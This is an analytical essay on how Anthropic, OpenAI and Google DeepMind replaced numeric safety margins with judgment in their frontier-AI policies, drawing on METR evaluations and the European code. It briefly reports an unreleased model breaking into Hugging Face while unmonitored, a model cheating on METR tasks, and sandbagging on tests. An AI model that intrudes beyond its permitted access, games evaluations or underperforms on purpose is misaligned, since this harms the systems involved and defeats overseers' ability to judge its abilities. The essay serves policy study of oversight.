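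Anthropic acknowledges in version 3.4 that it can't presently give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It now also considers lists of required safeguards for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to describe the kind of argument a developer should make. The main exception to this lack of detail is the threshold for automated AI research, whose definition still includes numbers.

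Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December. More changes may follow, since the company plans a separate framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

Flexible wording can also make a company act sooner. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). A rule tied to a test score would not have applied until a model could reach that score.

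### Karnofsky's case against rigid commitments

Holden Karnofsky has given the fullest defence of this approach. He worked with METR in 2023 to develop and promote the idea of responsible scaling policies, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its own policy, and led the development of version 3.0. He published his reasons the day it came out, speaking for himself and not for the company. In doing so, he defended his own work and criticised a design he had helped to invent.

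Karnofsky argues that the less confident people are that they can write a rule that will still be good in a few years, the more they should worry about binding themselves to it. If they don't foresee the future well enough, the commitment will make it harder for the company to do the right thing later, instead of the wrong thing. He was thinking mainly of the promise to pause, which version 3.0 dropped, but his argument also applies to the sixfold margin, which Anthropic chose when its models were still chat interfaces.

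Karnofsky gives security as an example. To meet the level 3 standard, the company concentrated on stopping thieves from taking model weights, mainly by limiting how much data could leave its systems. He thinks those limits were a reasonable bet, but he worries that the company neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks. He accepts part of the blame for having stressed the weights so much.

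Another problem with rigid rules, Karnofsky argues, is that staff who think a requirement is unreasonable may work hard to satisfy its wording and forget its purpose. AI researchers call this "goodharting", after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. Anthropic's old three-month testing deadline had a mild version of this effect.

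The most serious charge is that harsh consequences distort the assessment. Under the 2.x policy, a model above the next set of thresholds would have needed protection against government-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide it in the time available without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing the company nearly as much. Concluding that a model had crossed the thresholds could therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and he thought the public would have gained little, because other developers would have carried on. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models were below the thresholds. He doesn't believe the company made any unreasonable calls, but he didn't want its judgment to depend on withstanding that pressure.

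This testimony is valuable, but it supports the case against numbers less than it first appears to. The pressure Karnofsky describes arose after Anthropic had given up the sixfold margin, when its staff were making overall judgments, with no figure to constrain them, about a threshold with severe consequences. A supporter of fixed margins would say that this is when a developer needs a figure chosen in advance. Karnofsky's remedy was to reduce the consequences. A Risk Report only has to describe the level of risk, whatever it is, so its writers have less reason to slant their assessment.

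A fixed numeric margin wouldn't have removed the pressure either. Someone still has to choose the tasks, set the pass mark and decide how hard to try to elicit the model's abilities, and each of those choices can keep a model from being flagged. If the stakes are high enough, people will argue about whether the test was fair instead of whether the model is dangerous.

Karnofsky wants policies to create pressure, and he thinks public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. His main evidence is Anthropic's work to make its models resist jailbreaks on chemical and biological weapons. That work needed help from many departments with other priorities, and he believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same resistance without something very like its policy. The goals for level 4 had no such effect. They were so daunting and abstract that Anthropic seemed to have to choose between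 desperate gambles and ordinary gradual improvement.

He also found that publishing an argument can restrain a company. After Anthropic released a report on its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, when colleagues discussed changing how the safeguards worked or whom to exempt from them, somebody would often point out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. This made staff reluctant to weaken protections, though it didn't forbid any particular change. Supporters of fixed margins hope that a published number will create the same kind of embarrassment, but here it came from publishing a full account of what the company does.

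The weak point, as Karnofsky concedes, is that a company with the freedom to do the right thing can also do nothing. The policy obliges Anthropic to publish Risk Reports, but he doesn't think its wording can make them good. He relies instead on employees who take the work seriously and on outsiders who compare one company's reports with another's. He adds that a company without such employees would get little from a strict rule, because it would drop the rule as soon as it became expensive. That may be true, but outsiders would at least see the company drop the rule, while they may find it harder to notice a report that is slightly less thorough than the previous year's.

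### What other industries do

Anthropic took some of its 2024 procedure from safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In Britain, operators of offshore oil and gas installations have had to produce them since the public inquiry into the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, in which 167 people died. The reasoning was that an operator can obey every rule and still run a dangerous installation, because the people writing rules can't foresee how the parts of each installation will interact. Operators know their own installations best, so they should have to find the hazards and show that they have controlled them.

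The same reasoning applies with more force to AI. A rule about fire pumps may be good for decades because an oil platform changes slowly, but a list of tests for a language model can be out of date within a year. The developer also knows far more than anyone else about how its model was made and where it fails. Karnofsky draws a similar comparison with the regulation of medicines in the United States. If governments wanted to make AI risks low, he would recommend requiring developers to cover certain topics but letting them decide how to show that their products are safe.

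Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. The Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft when one of them caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and had treated the work as a box-ticking exercise. An AI developer whose earlier models have caused no catastrophe can easily make the same mistake, assuming that the next one won't either and gathering evidence just to complete the document.

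Offshore operators also have to convince a regulator, who can reject their case. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's own case is good enough. Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't ideal. In version 3.4, it recommends that third parties decide which developers have to make such arguments and which arguments are adequate. It would prefer this to happen under national regulation, with auditors and standards bodies doing some of the work until then.

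## What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers did with their numbers

Anthropic gave up its sixfold margin in October 2024, and within about six months Google DeepMind and OpenAI had also removed figures in effective compute from their frameworks. All three moved from numbers to judgment, but only Anthropic's figure was a margin. OpenAI and Google DeepMind used theirs to decide when to test. Google DeepMind also promised a buffer, which it described only as "adequate".

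### OpenAI's doubling rule

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, OpenAI promised to rate its models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It would release a model only if the risk with safeguards in place was medium or lower, and would develop a model further only if that risk was high or lower.

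OpenAI promised to test often enough to catch "any non-trivial capability change", including whenever effective compute had more than doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Its public summary, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, mentions tests at every doubling during training runs.

This schedule was tighter than Anthropic's fourfold rule. By Anthropic's estimates of growth in hardware and algorithms, the effective compute behind frontier models was doubling about every three and a half months, and a single large training run could pass several doublings much faster.

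However, a testing interval is not a safety margin. If OpenAI tests a model just below a threshold and correctly finds that it hasn't crossed, the model could still cross the next day as training continues. The next test triggered by compute would then come when the model has almost twice the effective compute it needed to become dangerous. A margin would have triggered a warning before that point, but OpenAI never said how early its warnings should come.

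OpenAI relied on forecasts. Its restrictions applied if a model reached a risk level or if the company forecast that it would. In one of its example scenarios, staff discover a much more effective prompting technique, revise their estimates, and conclude that a model still in training will reach the critical level for cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI then stops developing that model until it has safeguards that would bring the risk back down to the high level.

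A forecast like this can give more warning than a sixfold margin, and it accounts for the particular technique staff have found. But it gives no protection if it is too low. Mowshowitz thought the biggest danger in OpenAI's approach was that it might fail to predict a sudden jump when a prediction would matter most.

OpenAI also allowed for weak elicitation in the tests themselves. It promised to test the "worst known case", using tailored prompts and versions of the model without safeguards that were fine-tuned for the misuse being tested. Like Anthropic's 1 per cent clause, this did not cover techniques that nobody had invented yet.

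### What replaced the doubling

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, omits the doubling rule. OpenAI listed twelve key changes in the document but did not mention this one or give a reason for it.

One of OpenAI's general reasons for the new version could apply here. The company wrote that advances in reasoning could now unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm". If a model can improve a great deal while its training compute grows by only half, a rule that requires new tests when compute doubles will miss the improvement. But OpenAI used this point to explain why it needed faster automated tests, and didn't connect it with the old rule. The 2023 wording arguably covered the problem anyway, since it also called for new tests after a major algorithmic breakthrough. The company could have kept the doubling as a backstop.

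Under the 2025 version, OpenAI tests mainly before deployment. The framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, and any agentic system (one that carries out long tasks on its own) that substantially advances what such systems can do, even if only employees use it. It also covers an existing model if OpenAI significantly changes how people can use it, for example by letting customers fine-tune it, publishing its weights or adding important features. These triggers suit post-training enhancements better than a doubling of compute does, because an enhancement such as giving a model a browser doesn't change the compute used to train it.

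OpenAI's 2025 rule for testing models during training is weaker than its 2023 rule. The 2023 rule called for a test each time effective compute doubled, so a model trained with sixteen times the effective compute of the last one tested would be tested at two, four, eight and sixteen times that amount. Under the 2025 rule, OpenAI schedules a test during development only if its forecasts and analysis of possible harms suggest that the unfinished model could pose a severe risk.

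OpenAI still uses numbers within its procedure. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", which are scores fixed beforehand as a sign that a model may have crossed a capability threshold. If OpenAI sets these scores low enough, they create a margin. But it doesn't publish the scores in the framework or say how far below the level of real danger they should be, so readers can't work out what margin they provide.

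OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, uses "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, not just the scores. It can ask for slower studies, such as laboratory trials or attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous abilities. It then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which makes the final decision and may act without the group.

OpenAI wrote that it regards any one-time elicitation attempt as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. It promised to include this uncertainty in its assessments and to reassess its tests "as needed" when techniques improve, but set no deadline for reassessing them. Anthropic, by contrast, then required a new assessment after six months of improvements in elicitation.

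OpenAI comes closest to a margin in its passage on sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it would in real conditions. It suggests finding a way to elicit the model's full ability, or else assuming a conservative upper bound on how well the model would have done. That is a sensible way to treat an unreliable result, but OpenAI doesn't say how to calculate the bound.

One published number marks a capability threshold. OpenAI treats AI self-improvement as critical if a model brings about a generation of progress, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator. It leaves no margin, because several months of very fast progress have already happened by the time it is met. The leading indicator for the same threshold is "a superhuman research-scientist agent",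 which has no number attached.

### OpenAI's changes in 2026

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it complies with California's law and the European code. In it, OpenAI wrote that it considers "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. This is close to the wording of the code, which doesn't require a figure, and OpenAI didn't give one. In its announcement, the company described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

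As an example of a margin, OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Anthropic used the same default in its 2.x policy. This is a rule about the burden of proof. Staff can clear a model just below the threshold if they understand it very well, but they have to treat a poorly understood model as dangerous even though it may be far below the threshold. A sixfold margin would require the same distance for both models.

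That is arguably a better use of caution if the staff are honest about how much they know. But the protection shrinks as they become more confident, and a margin is supposed to cover errors such as overconfidence.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, attributes the company's new safeguards to a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and to early evidence that OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra might meet the critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face during testing. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that nobody was monitoring the model at the time because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do.

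OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework because the framework no longer fitted the systems the company was building. It also required a new kind of monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training in which a model is rewarded for good results) on any model at least as capable as its existing model, Sol. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent extra compute.

The comparison with Sol has some of the advantages of a fixed number. The company set the threshold in advance, and a model above it gets the monitoring even if testers believe the model is harmless. Somebody still has to decide whether a new model is as capable as Sol, which may be hard if it is better at some things and worse at others.

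The other changes concern written arguments. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

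According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November the company required models and their safeguards to pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and again before public release. OpenAI accepted that asking for stronger evidence slows releases but said it gained more confidence to proceed, EconoTimes reports in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. These reviews restored some of the pre-release scrutiny that the 2025 framework had left to forecasts. However, they take place when a model moves from one stage to the next, so a model that grows a great deal within the research stage doesn't automatically get another review.

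OpenAI published figures with these changes too. The August monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and by November the company could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Outsiders could in principle check both figures, which cover how fast the company reacts but not how much dangerous activity the monitors may miss. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, criticizes a similar gap across the industry. Its search of company frameworks and policy research found numbers for the level of capability that should force action, but none for what makes a safeguard adequate.

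### Google DeepMind's other six

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The company calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and it planned "early warning evaluations" to flag a model that might reach one before the next round of tests. It aimed to run these evaluations at every sixfold increase in effective compute and for every three months of fine-tuning progress. It would design them to leave an adequate safety buffer to cover the gap between rounds.

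Google DeepMind's factor of six set the interval between tests, whereas Anthropic's set the size of its buffer. Google DeepMind did not specify how far below the threshold the alarm should be. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets the promise as a buffer of at least sixfold. That interpretation is reasonable because, with a smaller buffer, a model could grow from just under the alarm to past the threshold before increased compute triggered another test.

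Even a sixfold margin would have been too small, because a model that grew sixfold after a clear result would be at the threshold by its next test, with no margin left for better elicitation or for the time the test takes. Under the growth estimates used earlier for Anthropic's timetable, allowing for three months of enhancements raises the necessary margin to about eightfold, and allowing for a month of testing as well raises it to between ten and eleven. Google DeepMind would therefore have needed a larger buffer than Anthropic to get the same protection, and it never committed to a size.

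Version 2.0, released in February 2025, contained neither figure. It refers to models flagged by an "alert threshold", which is similar to OpenAI's indicative thresholds. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), presented stronger security as the main improvement. When the company introduced version 3.0 that September, it cited lessons from using the earlier versions and changes in best practice. Those reasons could apply to almost any revision, and they don't explain what was wrong with testing at every sixfold increase.

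*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* has something closer to a margin. It adds Tracked Capability Levels, which lie below the critical ones. A model that reaches a tracked level gets an assessment and safeguards in proportion to the risk, before it reaches the critical level. Nick Joseph's yellow lines at Anthropic had much the same purpose.

In 2025, OpenAI removed its low and medium levels because they had played no practical part in its work, leaving high as the only level below critical.

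With a lower step, staff only have to decide whether the model has an easier ability, so they don't have to convert a test score into effective compute. They still don't know how close the model is to the harder ability. If the two abilities share a bottleneck, one new piece of scaffolding could give the model both.

### How general was the change?

| Developer and date | Number stated | What the number did | What replaced it |
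|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Fourfold effective compute; three months | Testing interval | Fourfold or six months as triggers, then no growth figure from 2026 |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Sixfold effective compute | Margin | A judgment that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Twofold effective compute | Testing interval | Tests before deployment, with unpublished indicative thresholds and overall judgment |
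| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Sixfold effective compute; three months of fine-tuning progress | Testing interval, with a buffer of no stated size | Alert thresholds, and later Tracked Capability Levels |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time | Capability threshold | OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework in August 2026 |

Of these three developers, only Anthropic stated a true numeric margin. It was also the only one to explain in detail why it changed its mind and to admit that it hadn't managed to apply the number properly. Anthropic looks worse than its rivals in a comparison of broken promises partly because it promised and reported more.

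OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its 2025 framework that its new Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports paralleled Anthropic's updated policy. It also drew some of its criteria for choosing which dangers to track from Meta's framework. The developers were following one another's policies, and only Anthropic had tried a numeric margin. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for overall judgment than it would be if each had tried a margin and separately found that it didn't work.

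In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR counted twelve companies with published policies, including Magic, Naver, Meta, G42 and Cohere. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies had promised to write such policies, and four more joined them later. Most of the twelve published their first policy after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did, so those three account for most of the early history of margins in effective compute.

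Developers may return to using numbers in another form. In late 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers agree on shared limits and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post. Developers could judge whether a model had reached a limit by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, alongside other tests. Like the similar measure that Anthropic proposed to track in 2023, perplexity wouldn't show gains from better tools. OpenAI didn't specify the threshold, and a limit of this kind would provide a margin only if developers had to act some distance before reaching it.

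## Margins in other units and rules that bind judgment

A developer can commit in advance to a margin measured in months, in the length of task a model can complete, or in the yearly chance of a catastrophe, rather than in multiples of compute. It can also leave the size of the margin to judgment but fix in advance who reviews the case, what they must see, and what happens if the case is weak.

### Six months of expected progress

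Under a calendar margin, a developer clears a model only if it expects that model, and any successors it could soon build, to stay below the threshold for a set period. The six-month rule in Anthropic's 2.x policies only determined when to test again. A six-month margin is more demanding because test results must be far enough below the threshold to allow for six months of expected capability gains.

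When METR evaluated OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it looked six months ahead. It asked whether anything OpenAI was likely to build in that time could make AI researchers more than ten times faster, or could acquire computers and money and keep itself running against human opposition. METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5 had covered future models only if they improved on GPT-5 by no more than GPT-5 had improved on o3, an older OpenAI model. METR came to see this as circular, because a reader who wants to know how much better the next models will be learns nothing from an assurance that they are safe if they aren't much better. It now prefers to define its forecasts by calendar time or growth in compute.

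A margin in months covers whatever arrives in those months, including new prompts and free scaffolding, so the developer doesn't have to express the effect of a tool such as a browser as an amount of compute. Outsiders can also check a date. But the developer still has to estimate how far capabilities will advance in six months, and the pace changes. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better AI systems.) If Anthropic had sized a six-month margin using the older rate, that margin would last about three months at the new one.

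Nor can any fixed number of months cover stolen weights, which a thief can keep.

### The length of task a model can complete

METR measures autonomous work in its own unit, the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each agent's success rate to the time a person needs. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

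Anthropic once used task length as a rough margin. Under version 2.1 of its policy, it considered both of its thresholds for automated AI research ruled out if a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. Once a model could do them, the company would start testing for the thresholds themselves and aim to have its level 3 security in place or nearly so. It didn't say how far eight-hour tasks were from the job of a junior researcher. If a month-long project of 160 working hours stands in for that job, the gap is a factor of 20.

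In its November 2025 evaluation, METR estimated the model's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It then projected the horizon forward by resampling its data to get a spread of plausible growth rates for OpenAI's models. It assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days earlier, which brought every projected date forward. For its worst case, METR took the figure that 97.5 per cent of the projections fell below. For April 2026, this was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured horizon. METR thought most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours, which it still considered too short for either danger.

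That fivefold allowance covers later models and measurement errors. METR looked for signs that it had underestimated the model instead of adding a separate factor for better elicitation. It let the model use up to 32 million tokens (short pieces of text) on each attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. It also tried OpenAI's Codex scaffolding, which did worse than METR's own and gave a horizon of less than an hour. OpenAI told METR that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, and METR took this on trust.

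The Codex result is reassuring about METR's scaffolding, but it also suggests that scaffolding alone can change one model's horizon by a factor of nearly three. METR couldn't run the two on exactly the same tasks, so the comparison is rough.

Other choices matter as much. At an 80 per cent success rate, the same model's horizon was about 30 minutes, less than a fifth of the usual figure. METR also marked 14 attempts as failures because the model had cheated, and found seven tasks that were probably faulty. If it had counted the cheating as success and dropped those tasks, the horizon would have been about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still thought far from concerning. Multiplying that by the same factor of five gives about 26 hours, above the 20-hour ceiling. This overstates the problem, because part of that factor already allows for measurement error, but a margin in hours still depends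 on how the tester scores the tasks.

### A worked example

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update from November, reports that task length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, task length would grow by a factor of about 3.2 in six months (2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2).

A developer that considers a 40-hour horizon dangerous and wants six months' warning has to trigger its alarm at a horizon of 40 ÷ 3.2, or about 12.5 hours. If testing takes another month, that threshold falls to a little over 10 hours.

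The result depends on the trend used. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time over its whole record at about 196 days (6.5 months), but growth had been faster in recent years.

| Time the margin must cover | Factor if task length doubles every 6.5 months | Factor if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| 7 months | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| 12 months | 3.6 | 10 |

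A developer that had relied on the long-run trend would have set its alarm threshold at 21 hours. At the current pace, models would go from 21 to 40 hours in a little over three months.

These are factors of task length and can't replace factors of compute. By Anthropic's 2024 estimates, effective compute grows roughly sixfold in six months. A "margin of three" in a policy would mean quite different things in the two units.

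The 3.2 figure also combines the effect of better elicitation with that of better training, because the trend runs through different models, and the newer ones have had more and better training as well as better prompts and tools. That combination is the right thing to forecast for a developer worried about its next model. But once a model is on sale or stolen, its training is finished and only the prompts and tools keep improving. To measure the effect of those improvements, METR would have to keep old models and retest them every few months with the latest methods.

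The unit is also limited in practice because testers run out of tasks. In 2025, METR combined the best attempts of all the agents it had tested and got a horizon of about 10 hours, a rough guide to how far its tasks could measure. By January it had few tasks left that the newest models failed. It has since added longer ones, and Kinniment and colleagues found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, more than the 20 hours METR was comfortable with a year earlier. METR had never said at what horizon the danger would begin, so no one can tell from its old figures how much margin is left, if any.

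METR has since turned to other questions. In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, it asks whether a developer's internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught, and how much automation is speeding up capability growth inside the company.

Task length is also an incomplete measure of capability. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff didn't find a single AI-designed evaluation useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Similarly, METR noticed in 2025 that agents that could solve hour-long coding problems made catastrophic errors in stocking a vending machine. A horizon measured on tidy software tasks therefore probably overstates what a model can do in cases where the danger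 depends on long independent work. It may be close to irrelevant for biological weapons, since a model could be dangerous by giving a person good advice for ten minutes.

### A yearly chance of catastrophe

A margin stated as a probability is closer to what people care about than one stated in hours or compute. Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed one in *Responsible Scaling*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group. They began with other industries' limits on accidents with many victims. In a survey they cite, the highest tolerated frequency for events that kill at least 1,000 people ranged from one in 10,000 to one in 10 billion a year. The frequencies that industries find broadly acceptable are generally a hundred times lower.

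They suggest, "very tentatively", that Anthropic place its level 4 threshold somewhere in that range and its level 3 threshold a hundred times lower. If the company chose one in 10,000 for level 4, a model would get level 3 safeguards once its risk reached one in a million. The company would estimate a model's risk without counting its safeguards, so good filters couldn't keep a dangerous model in a lower category. It would also count only the risk that AI adds to existing risk.

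Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted an absolute limit because Anthropic's tentative definition of level 4 was relative. A model would reach level 4 when the risk of misuse through AI in some field equalled the risk from all other sources. They put the risk of a biological catastrophe from those other sources at perhaps one in 100 a year, a hundred times the most lenient limit in the survey. Estimates of this risk also vary, so a company could choose the one that suited it.

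A probability estimate covers every route to harm, so it should rise if a new tool makes an attack more likely, whether or not anyone can express the tool's effect as compute. But nobody can observe a risk of one in a million a year, so the figure has to come from a chain of guesses. Suppose one analyst guesses that 100 groups a year would try to misuse a model, and that the model would add one in a million to each group's chance of success. The yearly risk is then one in 10,000, which is the level 4 limit. If a colleague guesses ten groups and one in ten million, the risk is one in a million, which is the level 3 limit. Both sets of guesses are defensible, but their results differ by a factor of 100, which is the entire margin between the two limits.

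The range of tolerated frequencies spans a factor of a million, so the starting point is even looser. Anderson-Samways and colleagues accept that it may not be possible to quantify some risks, even by subjective judgment, and would use descriptive thresholds alongside the numbers. They want a government or industry body to standardise the method eventually. Without such a body, a company could meet almost any probability limit by adjusting its assumptions.

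### The European code's margin

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's code is more specific about what its margin must cover, though it sets no number. Developers have to allow for weak elicitation and later gains in capability, and also for safeguards that attackers get around or disable. They also have to consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past.

A developer that signs the code must sort risks into measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose how much risk to accept, but can't adjust their tolerance just before a release because they have to define the tiers in advance. The code weakens this protection a little by letting a developer confirm its framework as late as two weeks before a model goes on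 sale, when it may well already have test results. The developer can also revise the framework later, if it records what it changed and why and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days.

The code's best rule for later enhancements concerns when developers must update their reports, not the size of the margin. In its report on a model, the developer must list the foreseeable conditions under which its argument for safety would no longer hold. For example, the argument might fail if public scaffolding lets the model complete a simulated attack on a company network. If that happens, the developer must update the report. It must also do so if giving the model new tools, more computing power while it answers, or a role in a new kind of system materially undermines the argument. Even without such changes, developers must update the reports on their most capable models every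 six months, with some exceptions.

A breach of this commitment would be observable, and the commitment deals with gains that a multiple of compute might miss. Its weakness is that the developer writes the conditions, so it can choose unlikely ones or word them so vaguely that nobody can tell when they have occurred. The AI Office sees the full list, but the public may get only a summary.

Outside the code, European law does set a threshold in compute. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* site, the experts who led the chapter's drafting warned that hundreds of models might exceed that threshold within a few years, although they had written the chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies. They suggested that the Commission raise the threshold or explore measures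 other than compute. A legal limit is harder to revise than a company's own policy, so an outdated figure can stay in force for some time.

### Forecasts, reviewers and the burden of proof

Judgment is easier to check if people write down what they expect before they see the results. Under the code, a developer has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, and state its assumptions. Anthropic's informal forecasts under version 2.1 covered test scores as well. A company that keeps such forecasts can learn how wrong it tends to be. If its past forecasts of task length were usually too low by a factor of two, it has a good reason to make its next margin at least that large.

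That needs a track record, and in November 2025 METR had been making forward projections for only about eight months. A forecast also has to be narrow enough to be proved wrong, and a ten-year range is too wide. Even a badly wrong forecast changes nothing unless a rule sets a consequence for the error.

Outside reviewers have the advantage of having no product to launch. The code requires independent evaluators unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. A developer that finds nobody must treat the missing review as an extra source of uncertainty. Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted outsiders to verify individual test results from level 3 onwards, since a sound method can still produce a misleading result.

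How much a reviewer can do depends on the terms of the review. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max over about two weeks, and near the end OpenAI warned it that a bug might have affected its results. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report. METR said this requirement had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the exercise as robust oversight. It also relied on answers from OpenAI that it hadn't verified. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) credits the same method with raising its confidence in the GPT-5 evaluation.

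A year later, METR had better terms at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could share its main conclusions freely and tell readers where its findings depended on redacted information. But it faced a related problem because Anthropic, to keep information from competitors, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR about much of its reasoning.

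The third rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, so uncertainty counts against release. Under the European code, a company may go ahead only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, and must also act if it can foresee that they soon won't be. Anthropic recommends a "strong argument" in version 3.4 but commits itself to one in only some competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model.

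Putting the burden of proof on the developer is a sensible way to handle unknown enhancements, because a developer that can't say what tools might add to a model hasn't made its case. But this works only if somebody outside the company can reject the case, as a regulator can reject an offshore operator's.

### The numbers in Anthropic's current policy

Anthropic still uses figures in version 3.4 to define its threshold for automated AI research. A model can reach this threshold in two ways, one of which is to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five.

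The second is a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models developed without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that progress would probably speed up further.

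Doubling the rate here means fitting two years of progress into one. If effective compute normally rises ninefold in a year, as in Anthropic's illustration, doubling the rate would mean a rise of about 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling the nine would give only 18-fold, which would set the threshold far too low.

These figures define the threshold but set no fixed margin before it. The word "expect" gives some warning, and Anthropic relied on that word when it told investors in November that it had met the threshold. How much warning it gives depends on how far ahead the company looks and how sure it has to be.

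The figures are also hard to apply. METR's central estimate for Anthropic, about double the earlier pace, falls almost exactly on the threshold. In terms of Anthropic's illustration, METR's range runs from about 17-fold growth a year to 729-fold. METR also compared progress with a single period from 2024 and 2025, which isn't quite the baseline Anthropic specifies. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July, when it clarified that steady progress wouldn't count, even if AI was offsetting a slowdown elsewhere. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and wrote that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements.

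## Did the change weaken the commitments and make them untestable?

Critics of Anthropic's rewrites usually charge that the company now promises less, that its wording is vaguer, and that nobody could prove it had broken a commitment. Any one of these can be true without the others. If a town raises a speed limit from 50 to 60, the rule is less strict, but it is just as clear and as easy to enforce. If the town instead puts up signs asking for "a safe speed", the rule is vaguer, though it may be stricter on an icy night. And a limit of exactly 50 can't be enforced if nobody can measure speed, which was roughly the problem with Anthropic's sixfold buffer.

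### SaferAI's downgrade

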